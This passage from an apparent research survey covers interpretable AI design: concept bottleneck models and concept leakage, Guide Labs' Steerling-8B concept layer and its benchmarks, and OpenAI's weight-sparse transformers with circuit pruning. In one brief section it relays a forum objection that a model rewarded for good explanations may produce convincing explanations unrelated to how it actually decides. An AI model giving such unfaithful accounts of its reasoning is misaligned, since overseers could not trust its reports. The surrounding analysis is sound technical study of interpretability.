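Adding a nonlinear step before the concept scores made the choice of concepts matter, and accuracy with random strings fell by about 25 points, to near 60 percent. Guessing would get 1 percent, so the meaningless concepts still carried plenty of information about the category. Another safeguard is to limit how many concepts each category may use. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes earlier work in which this limit made random concepts less effective, and *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares models at about 30 concepts per category.

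A concept embedding model replaces each single score with a vector, a list of numbers. For each concept, the network computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the probability *p* that the concept is present:

$$e = p\,e^{+} + (1-p)\,e^{-}$$

Both vectors depend on the image, so they can carry details that the concept's name does not cover. Saralajew and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy on CUB depends on these details. With species-level labels, the embedding model was right 76.9 percent of the time and an ordinary bottleneck 72.6 percent. The researchers then trained new classifiers using only the concept scores that a user sees, and accuracy fell to 69.7 percent for the embedding model and 69.0 percent for the bottleneck. Most of the embedding model's lead therefore came from information that its scores did not contain. With labels for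 individual photographs, the embedding model led by nine points overall but trailed by five when only the scores were used.

A more direct method is a side channel, which gives *f* both the concepts and some unnamed numbers computed from the image. When Espinosa Zarlenga added 500 of these numbers to the 22 bird concepts, accuracy rose from 47.6 to 73.3 percent. Some language models with concept layers also have a channel for unknown concepts (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*).

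The side channel weakens the explanation because *f* may rely on it even for information the concepts could supply. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure this reliance by replacing the side channel's input with a value that does not depend on the image and counting how often the prediction stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy often changed their predictions. Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for such changes. On a task of judging from photographs whether celebrities look young, the penalty moved most of the weight in a linear *f* from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair, while accuracy fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 percent.

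### Concept leakage

Concept scores can also carry hidden information about the label without any side channel. Suppose neither crows nor grackles have a white breast, but *g* gives crows a score of 0.02 for that concept and grackles 0.06. A reader would take both scores to mean "no white breast", while *f* can use the difference to tell the species apart. This is concept leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga defines it with mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks information about the label if

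$$I(\hat{C}_j; Y) > I(C_j; Y)$$

where *Ĉ<sub>j</sub>* is the model's representation of the concept and *C<sub>j</sub>* is its true value. Leakage does not reduce accuracy, so ordinary tests miss it, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out.

Joint training encourages leakage. When Saralajew and colleagues added the label loss to one model, the accuracy with which species could be predicted from its concept scores rose from 43 to 55 percent, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4 to 70.6 percent.

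One way to detect leakage is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer describe the pictures, and retrain the model. A model that relies on what the concepts mean should then do no better than guessing. Park ran this test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Models that pass only yes-or-no concepts to *f* fell to 1 percent accuracy. A model with continuous scores and machine-generated concepts still reached 65.3 percent, almost as high as with the correct labels.

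Other tests estimate the extra information directly. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) that such estimates depend on the classifier used to make them. They validated their own measure mainly on synthetic data. A low value can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary bottleneck had a leakage of 0.052, an embedding model 0.098 and an energy-based model 0.002. The energy-based model's leakage was low because it predicted the label from the image, not from its concepts.

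Rounding every score to yes or no removes small differences like the one between 0.02 and 0.06. In Park's comparisons, this lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points on three image datasets. The hidden-class model, which also uses yes-or-no concepts, more than made up the loss. However, rounding does not stop *g* from recognising the species first and then filling in the concepts that go with it. Saralajew and colleagues found signs of this in a model that computed each score from a small patch of the image. When they trained it on species-level labels, its scores for body, wing and tail concepts came mostly from the bird's head.

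Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign, and that the unnamed part of the model should hold what the concepts miss while information about each concept stays in the part that a user edits. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss for predictions made with all the true concepts filled in. With this loss, the model with 500 unnamed numbers responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs for each species matched those of the bottleneck without leakage. Two separately trained copies of that bottleneck shared about as many.

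This is a good argument for preferring a partial explanation to a much less accurate model. It is weaker evidence that the leaky model is equally interpretable, because the comparison ignores the combined effect of hundreds of smaller unnamed inputs, which presumably account for the extra 26 points of accuracy. The same loss also made an ordinary network with no bottleneck respond to corrections, so a model can respond to corrections even if most of its prediction does not go through the concepts.

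### When does the gap really close?

The accuracy gap closes without help from a side channel when the concepts contain what the task needs and *f* is flexible enough to use them. Debot and Marra tested this on adding two handwritten digits, where the identities of the digits determine the answer. Flexible models trained only for accuracy still used their side channels, but those trained with the penalty did not, and they remained accurate. Models with a linear *f* could not do the same because a linear *f*, like a GAM without pairwise terms, cannot represent interactions, so it needs a side channel to supply combinations of concepts. Part of the accuracy lost to a bottleneck can therefore come from keeping *f* simple, even when the list of concepts is complete.

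Results on CUB are harder to interpret. Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers the concepts that annotators had recorded for each photograph, and the best one identified the species only 37.5 percent of the time, while published concept models exceed 70 percent. The annotations contain errors, and a network can detect gradations that a yes-or-no label loses, so 37.5 percent is not a strict upper limit for concept models. But when they limited each concept score to a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, species accuracy from the scores fell from 72 to 43 percent. Much of the usual accuracy seems to come from recognising the whole bird.

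They also blurred the body part that each concept refers to. In an embedding model, the concept's score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the predicted species changed in 19 percent of cases. The 0.4-point gap that Tapli and colleagues achieved with a stronger image network could be a real improvement or another case of such leakage, and they acknowledge that models trained to imitate a probe still need testing for it.

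## Can a large language model be built interpretable without falling behind?

Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, is a language model with 8 billion parameters (learned weights). Before it outputs a token (a word or piece of a word), it expresses its internal state partly in terms of more than 33,000 named concepts. In paired tests on small models, the layer that does this raised the loss only slightly, and the increase did not grow with compute. The finished model scores below most models of its size, but those models used more compute. Part of each prediction bypasses the named concepts through two unnamed channels, and accuracy fell when the developers trained a model without one of them.

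### Earlier designs

The Backpack language model, a 2023 design, gives each word in its vocabulary several fixed "sense vectors" meant to capture the word's different meanings. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the network uses the context only to choose a non-negative weight for each vector, and that the weighted sum gives the prediction. A sense vector therefore always pushes the prediction in the same direction, and the context changes only how strongly it pushes.

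Codebook features, from 2024, replace a network's internal state with a combination of a few entries from a learned list. A reader can see which entries were active, although nobody labels the entries in advance. Gao and colleagues note that the published tests used relatively small models and few tasks.

CB-LLMs (2025) add a concept bottleneck to a language model, along with a channel that has no named concepts. Training tries to remove information about the bottleneck's concepts from that channel. Madsen and colleagues, who developed Steerling, object that the concept lists were narrow. For one news dataset, the concepts covered categories such as world, sport, business and technology.

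### A library of 33,732 labels

A concept layer for general text needs concept labels for that text, which did not exist at the scale of a trillion tokens. Madsen and colleagues built a system called Atlas to produce them. They divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, most about 150 tokens long, and had another language model, Mistral-Small, tag each chunk. This gave 14 million distinct tags. A program grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. Mistral-Small named the remaining clusters, and further rounds merged near-duplicates.

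The final library has 33,732 labels. Nearly all are topics, and the rest cover tone, demographic references and a few matters related to AI alignment. A smaller model learned to assign the labels and then annotated the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

These labels are noisy. Mistral-Small rated how well they fitted from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text). The smaller model's labels averaged 2.94 on unseen chunks, compared with 3.50 for labels derived directly from the original tags. A label also shows only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, not which words express it.

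### Splitting one token's score

A transformer, the standard network for language, computes a hidden state for each position in the text. In Steerling this is a list of 4,096 numbers. To score a possible token, the model multiplies each number by a weight specific to that token and adds up the products. The concept layer comes just before this step and splits the hidden state *h* into three parts:

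$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Each named concept has a learned direction, which is also a list of 4,096 numbers, and an activation between 0 and 1 that depends on the text. The first part, *k̂*, is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its activation. The second part, *û*, is a similar sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself. The residual *ε* is what remains. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at each position.

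Because the scoring step only multiplies and adds, the score of a token *y* splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Here *k<sub>i</sub>* and *K<sub>i</sub>* are the activation and direction of named concept *i*, *u<sub>j</sub>* and *U<sub>j</sub>* are those of unnamed concept *j*, and *W<sub>y</sub>* holds the token's weights. Take an invented hidden state of just two numbers, (2.0, 1.0), and suppose the weights for the token "lease" are (2, 1). The score is 2 × 2.0 + 1 × 1.0 = 5.0, and it might split like this:

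| Part | Share of the hidden state | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Named concept, "tenant-landlord law" | 0.8 × (1.5, 0.5) = (1.2, 0.4) | 2.8 |
| Unnamed concept | 0.5 × (1.0, 0.8) = (0.5, 0.4) | 1.4 |
| Residual | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.8 |
| Total | (2.0, 1.0) | 5.0 |

Setting the named concept's activation to zero in this sum, with the other parts unchanged, lowers the score for "lease" by exactly 2.8, to 2.2. If a rival token has a score of 4.0 that the concept does not affect, "lease" goes from 2.7 times as likely as the rival to about a sixth as likely.

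The split is exact because the residual is defined as the remainder. If the direction for "tenant-landlord law" were replaced with a random one, the residual would change to compensate and the total would still be 5.0. Steerling also has about 135,000 concept directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so many different combinations of concepts add up to the same hidden state. An exact split therefore doesn't guarantee that a concept's name describes what its direction contributes; that depends on training.

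### How training gives the concepts meaning

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It is trained to predict randomly hidden tokens, and it generates text by filling in blocks of 64 hidden tokens. Its main training loss measures how badly it predicts the hidden tokens, and three other losses shape the concept layer.

The concept loss compares the activations of named concepts with the chunk's labels. Since a label applies to a whole chunk, the loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once among the chunk's hidden tokens:

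$$k^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what remains of the hidden state after subtracting the correctly labelled concepts, which shrinks the residual. The independence loss penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts, to stop them from carrying the same information.

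With the residual included, the layer passes on the same hidden state it received, so on its own it does not restrict what the model can predict. Madsen and colleagues discourage the model from relying on the residual by randomly blanking it out during training, first at a rate of 10 percent and later 30 percent.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version with no residual, in which the layer passed on only the named and unnamed concepts. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two versions in models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Without the residual, the loss was higher throughout training, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, levelled off at about 31 percent instead of 36. Guessing would get 25 percent, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half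 of the model's advantage over chance. This is the clearest loss of accuracy in the project, and it occurred even though the model still had its unnamed concepts.

The finished model seems to depend less on its residual. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the model had already been trained with the residual, so the test does not show that a model of this size could do without it from the start.

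### The scaling experiment

To measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, each with and without the layer. For each of these four families, they set four compute budgets, trained four to six sizes of model at each budget, and estimated the lowest loss achievable at that budget. They then fitted a power law, in which the loss is proportional to *C*<sup>*α*</sup>, where *C* is compute, and a formula with a floor below which the loss would never fall.

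| Family | Exponent *α* | Fitted floor (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

In the summary published with the report, Madsen and colleagues say that the interpretable models improve at the same rate as the others, with a small constant gap, but the exponents show the interpretable models improving slightly faster. When compute rises tenfold, the loss falls by about 13 percent in ordinary autoregressive models and 15 percent in those with a concept layer. For diffusion models, the figures are 11 and 15 percent. The gap therefore narrowed over the tested range.

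The report attributes the steeper slopes to the layer's share of the parameters. With a fixed library, that share is 89 percent in the smallest model but only 4 percent in Steerling, so the layer hurts the small models disproportionately. For autoregressive models, the best number of parameters also grows faster with compute when the layer is present, with an exponent of 0.62 instead of 0.53.

These trends should not be extended far. The fitted floors imply that with enough compute, models with the layer would predict text better than models without it. That is implausible, because much of the floor reflects how unpredictable the text is, which a concept layer cannot change. The intervals are also very wide.

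Madsen and colleagues say the experiment covers three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets they list for the four families run from 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> to about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling used 7.6 × 10<sup>22</sup>, about 250 times the largest of these. The formula with a floor predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling. The actual loss was 2.72, which is worse than predicted but close for such a large extrapolation. The report includes no model of Steerling's size without the concept layer, so the layer's effect on loss at 8 billion parameters has not been measured directly.

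Ismail and colleagues trained models of three sizes in both families, with and without the layer, and found that the layer made almost no difference to average accuracy on five benchmarks throughout training.

### Does interpretability improve with scale?

Madsen and colleagues also tracked four measures of interpretability, and all four improved with compute in both kinds of model. Forecasts from the small diffusion models came fairly close to Steerling's results:

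| Measure | Forecast | Steerling |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of named and unnamed parts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Share of the score from the concept layer | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| Match between concept names and promoted tokens (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and data. Larger models detected concepts better and kept the two parts more distinct, while more training text improved the match between names and tokens. This may be because a larger hidden state has more room for concepts and more text makes their meanings clearer. However, Steerling's overlap was 1.55, worse than the 0.62 predicted by a forecast that separated size from data. Later fine-tuning to follow instructions raised the overlap to 2.86 but slightly improved the share from the concept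 layer and the name match.

The developer chose these measures, and training targets the first two directly and the third indirectly. A concept loss of 0.002 is also weak evidence that the layer recognises concepts. In its test, the Atlas annotator assigned about eight of 33,732 labels to each chunk, so a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. Guide Labs reports better evidence, an AUC of 96.2 percent for detecting known concepts in unseen text.

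The share of the score from the concept layer counts both named and unnamed concepts. In the "lease" example, that share would be 84 percent, although the named concept supplied only 56 percent. Giving the unnamed channel more capacity can raise the share. In one small-scale test, it was about 80 percent when the unnamed directions were compressed to save parameters and about 90 percent when they were not. The 87.6 percent is therefore an upper limit on how much of the score, measured this way, comes from concepts that people named in advance.

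People can still try to interpret the unnamed concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* does this post hoc, by looking at the tokens each direction promotes most.

The fourth measure is the most informative, because no loss directly trains concept directions to promote matching tokens. But Mistral-Small both named the concepts and judged whether the tokens match them.

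### Benchmarks against models with more compute

Steerling was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Madsen and colleagues compared it with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. The last column below leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling | Average, seven benchmarks | Average without GSM8K |
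|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling is about six points, or 11 percent, behind. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability, because Steerling had less compute, which probably lowered its score, and the models also differ in training data and methods. Late in Steerling's main training run, the developers also hid too many tokens at once, a problem unrelated to interpretability, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. A second, shorter stage of training recovered much of that loss.

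Other differences favour Steerling. Its second training stage included extra mathematics and raised its GSM8K score from 14.0 to 44.4 percent, compared with 13.1 for LLaMA2 and 17.4 for DeepSeek. Without GSM8K, Steerling falls behind both. LLaDA, also a diffusion model, had about twice the compute and led by ten points overall, mainly because it scored higher on knowledge and mathematics.

The gap was wider after instruction tuning. Steerling averaged 33.6 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 45.4 for five similar models, and beat only LLaMA2. The small paired models are much better evidence of how the concept layer affects performance than any of these comparisons, but they don't show whether the layer makes instruction tuning less effective.

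### Do the named concepts drive the output?

The forum post *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. A model rewarded for good explanations may learn to produce them without changing how it reaches its answers. The post offers no experiment, and the strongest version of its objection conflicts with the model's design, since changing a concept's activation in the final sum necessarily changes the scores of tokens aligned with that concept. But the concept's name may still be a poor description of what the activation represents.

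One of Madsen and colleagues' own tests shows that two models can predict equally well and split their scores equally exactly while one has much less accurate concept names. For part of training, they replaced the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels about half the time, to limit leakage. In a small model, phasing out these replacements completely during the main training run left language performance unchanged, but the match between names and tokens stalled at about 2.6 out of 5 instead of reaching 3.7. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a concept called "sports" might also carry information about gender.

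Their human study tested the names in the library. Nine people saw lists of words that were unusually common in text labelled with one of 100 concepts. They judged 55 percent of the lists to form a recognisable concept and 17 percent to be incoherent or noisy. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants and 2.72 or less for names of similar but different concepts. In this small sample, the Atlas names therefore fit the labelled text at least as well as human ones. The study did not examine what the concepts do inside Steerling.

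Madsen and colleagues tested the model itself by steering it, which meant adding a concept's direction to the hidden state while the model was writing. Mistral-Small then rated the text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and, separately, for quality. Late in the main training run, the average concept score over 72 concepts was 0.03 without intervention, 0.91 when the prompt described the concept, and 1.07 with steering. But steered text scored only 0.97 for quality, compared with 1.59 for prompted text, and about a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly the researchers steered toward them.

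They then trained the model to respond to steering, partly by rewarding it for using words typical of the added concept. The concept score rose to 1.25 and quality to 1.06. In a separate test of 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) found that steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and kept 84 percent of the original text quality.

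These results show that many of the directions have roughly the effect their names suggest, some even before the special training. They are weaker evidence that Steerling relies on the same concepts when it writes normally, because pushing hard on a direction can change the text even if the model rarely uses that direction. A better test would remove a named concept from ordinary predictions and check whether the model loses only the ability tied to that concept. Nguyen gives examples of removal, such as suppressing tenancy law in a reply about a withheld deposit, but the published scores are all for adding concepts.

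### What remains opaque

Even if every concept name were accurate, the concept layer would explain only the last step of the computation. A user can see that "tenant-landlord law" added 2.8 to the score of "lease", but not how the 32 transformer layers below computed the concept's relevance. Madsen and colleagues themselves call Steerling "not a fully transparent model" in their summary. Other designs, such as transformers in which most weights are zero, are meant to make those lower layers readable.

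Steerling partly helps with the earlier steps. A program estimates which words in a prompt mattered by gradually replacing the model's representation of a hidden token with that of the actual word and adding up the effect on the score. This works more naturally in a diffusion model, which has learned what a hidden token means. The method indicates which words had influence, but not what the network did with them.

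The model can also retrieve similar passages from its training data. Guide Labs' release announcement says these passages "drove the output", but the technical report explicitly claims only similarity, not causation.

### Distance from the frontier

Steerling was trained on 320 graphics chips for about three weeks. Outside estimates suggest that leading models have for years used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training, a level about 130 times Steerling's total. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above that level pose systemic risk. The models in the benchmark table date from 2023 to early 2025, so matching them would still leave Steerling far behind the best models of late 2026.

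Madsen and colleagues expect the concept layer to make up less than 1 percent of a frontier model's parameters. This estimate assumes the concept library stays the same size, but they also hope to expand it to millions of concepts. At Steerling's width, a million named concepts would need about 8 billion parameters, as many as the whole current model has, unless their directions were compressed like those of the unnamed concepts.

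Leading models also go through extensive reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and actions, whereas Steerling's training ended with supervised examples. Rewards for correct answers could encourage concept leakage, as joint training does in image models. Madsen and colleagues suggest rewards that depend on which concepts a model uses, but they have not yet tested this.

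## What happens when most of a network's weights are forced to zero?

Steerling's concept layer leaves the layers below it opaque. Weight-sparse training constrains the whole network, forcing nearly all of its weights to zero so that each neuron has few connections to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that the circuits for simple tasks in such models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. However, the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable capability, and the team thinks they are unlikely ever to match leading models.

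### Why dense networks are hard to read

In an ordinary, or dense, network, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to nearly every neuron in the next layer. Individual neurons also tend to respond to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

Suppose a network must record three features with two numbers. It can give each feature its own direction, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products and turns negative totals into zero. If only the first feature is present, the stored numbers are (1, 0) and the checks correctly give 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are both present, the stored numbers are (0.5, 0.87) and the checks give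 about 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features appear at half strength.

This compression works well when features rarely occur together. But the first number is positive for one feature and negative for the other two, so it has no single meaning on its own.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, deliberately produced superposition in a small language model. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer could be active at once. They then trained a dense layer to imitate one of these sparse layers, and each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse ones.

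Neurons in ordinary dense models may be less tangled than this suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that a dense language model's computations can be described as sparsely using its neurons as using sparse autoencoders, which researchers built to untangle neurons.

A limit on the number of nonzero weights discourages superposition. A neuron needs ten nonzero weights to read a concept spread over ten numbers, but only one if a single number holds the concept. A zero weight also guarantees that the two parts it would connect do not interact directly. In a dense network, a small weight might be useful or might be interference, a side effect of features sharing neurons. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the absence of interference weights the big advantage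 of the method, but says it comes at "a terrible cost" in training.

### Training with one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next token of Python code. Most of the models have eight layers and a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, called channels. Each layer reads from some channels and adds its results back to them. Attention heads move information between tokens, while neurons process each token separately.

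Each training step begins with an ordinary update to all the weights. The program then keeps the same fraction of weights in every matrix, choosing those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. The network starts dense, and the fraction of weights kept shrinks steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80 percent for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

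The program also allows at most a quarter of the activations at each point in a layer to be nonzero. It keeps one component dense, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token. People can read the table directly as a record of which tokens tend to follow which, and it means the few nonzero weights elsewhere don't have to store those pairs.

### Finding and measuring a circuit

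To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of some Python code. In one, the model must choose whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must choose whether to follow a variable with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, a pruning program searches for the smallest circuit that can do the task. The nodes of a circuit are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

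Every node has a switch. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data, so it no longer carries information about the current text. The program adjusts the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. It then keeps the fewest nodes that reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent.

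The interpretability score is the geometric mean of the number of edges in the circuits for the 20 tasks. This stops one huge circuit from dominating the score, since circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges average 100. A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so the team also studied by hand three circuits that looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day.

### How a model closes a string

The circuit for choosing a quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

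1. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token so far, and gives more weight to tokens whose keys match the query. It then returns the weighted average of the tokens' values. Here the key comes from the neuron that detects any quotation mark, and the value comes from the neuron that identifies the mark's type.

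With invented numbers, suppose the query is 1, the key is 5 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at nine other tokens, and the value is 2 for a double mark. The weight on the opening mark is *e*<sup>5</sup>/(*e*<sup>5</sup> + 9), or 94 percent, so the head returns about 1.9. For a single mark, the value is −2 and the head returns about −1.9. A positive result raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative one raises the score of a closing single mark.

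The model can still do the task almost perfectly with everything outside the circuit switched off. Switching off only the circuit severely damaged performance across the 20 tasks. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. The team therefore hopes that people could find such a circuit by following the connections, without first choosing a task.

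### A failure that the bracket circuit predicted

In a second task, the model must decide whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. The model detects each opening bracket, and an attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A second head then predicts two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold.

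Because the model averages over tokens instead of counting brackets, it can fail on long nested lists. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2 and a flat list with one has an average of 0.1, so the model gets both right. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.1, and the model closes it with one bracket instead of two.

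Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. They also put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, which raised the average and made the model wrongly predict two closing brackets. This is better evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram, because the prediction could have failed, and it exposed a fault with long lists that dense models of similar capability share.

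The bracket circuit is harder to isolate than the string circuit. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out of their simplified description add another 1,217. The researchers also removed redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without starting from the task.

### The capability-interpretability frontier

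When the team set more of a model's weights to zero without changing the total number of weights, circuits became smaller but the loss rose. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights reduced both loss and circuit size. A wider model has more places to put its nonzero weights and fewer of them per neuron. Larger models therefore improved the best available trade-off between loss and circuit size. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger.

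The 16-fold difference in circuit size comes from comparing a sparse and a dense model with similar loss. The sparse model needed more compute to reach that loss, so with equal compute, the dense model would predict better.

Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. If one weight in 1,000 were nonzero, a model with 50 million nonzero weights would have 50 billion weights in total. In circuits for harder tasks, some nodes still serve several purposes. The team hopes to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and search them for patterns that also occur in leading models.

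### Why sparse training is inefficient

Most of the inefficiency comes from hardware. Graphics chips have special units for multiplying dense blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the chip's other units, according to the paper's appendix. The nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered irregularly, so the chip must either multiply mostly zeros or use the slower units. The team found the slower units more efficient only when fewer than 1 percent of the weights were nonzero. Some chips can skip zeros if every group of four weights contains at least two zeros, but this at most doubles the speed.

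Training has further problems:

- To decide which weights to keep, the program needs an update for every weight, including those that are currently zero. Computing these updates means multiplying two dense matrices.
- The optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, stores running averages for every weight. Discarding most of these averages made training worse.
- Training works much better when the network starts dense and becomes sparse slowly, so much of it happens before the network is very sparse.
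- Many neurons stop responding to anything during training, which wastes compute.

The team sees considerable room for improvement but thinks weight-sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones. Even a chip designed for them would need extra space for wiring that could carry any weight to any arithmetic circuit. The team therefore considers it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model from scratch this way or to use the method to fully interpret an existing one.

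### Does pruning find the model's real circuits?

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks, but on a third only two of the sparse models did. Drori then made a nonsense version of a task about matching pronouns to names, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95 percent of the time, though it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the real task. Pruning can therefore produce a circuit for a task the full model does not perform.

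In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori pruned it using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that used only this shortcut. These circuits failed when both people had the same gender, while the full model was right 81 percent of the time in those cases.

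Drori fixed switched-off nodes at zero rather than at their average values, and acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful circuits. With averages, however, the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. The criticism applies to pruning, not sparse training, and does not undermine the bracket result, because the full model failed as predicted. The 16-fold figure is less certain because it depends on pruning, and Drori recommends rechecking it with a more faithful method.

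Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a related problem in models that predict steps in simple logical proofs. A dense model and one with 75 percent of its weights at zero appeared to use many of the same attention heads, but much of this overlap disappeared when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random. Their models have about 416 million weights, and the sparse versions keep between 10 and 75 percent of them nonzero. Some sparse versions therefore exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights, but they perform a much narrower task than writing Python and are far less sparse.

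### Can people interpret individual weights?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) avoided pruning by testing one weight at a time on ordinary text. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and proposed up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters.

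To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not, and measured how much of the lost performance returned each time. A weight passed if the first test recovered at least 75 percent of the loss and the second at most 25 percent. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, which excluded rules such as "always". For example, one weight in the OpenAI model matters at the Python keywords "import" and "from". Restoring it there recovered all of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered none.

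| Model | Nonzero weights passing on one new sample of text | Passing reliably over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
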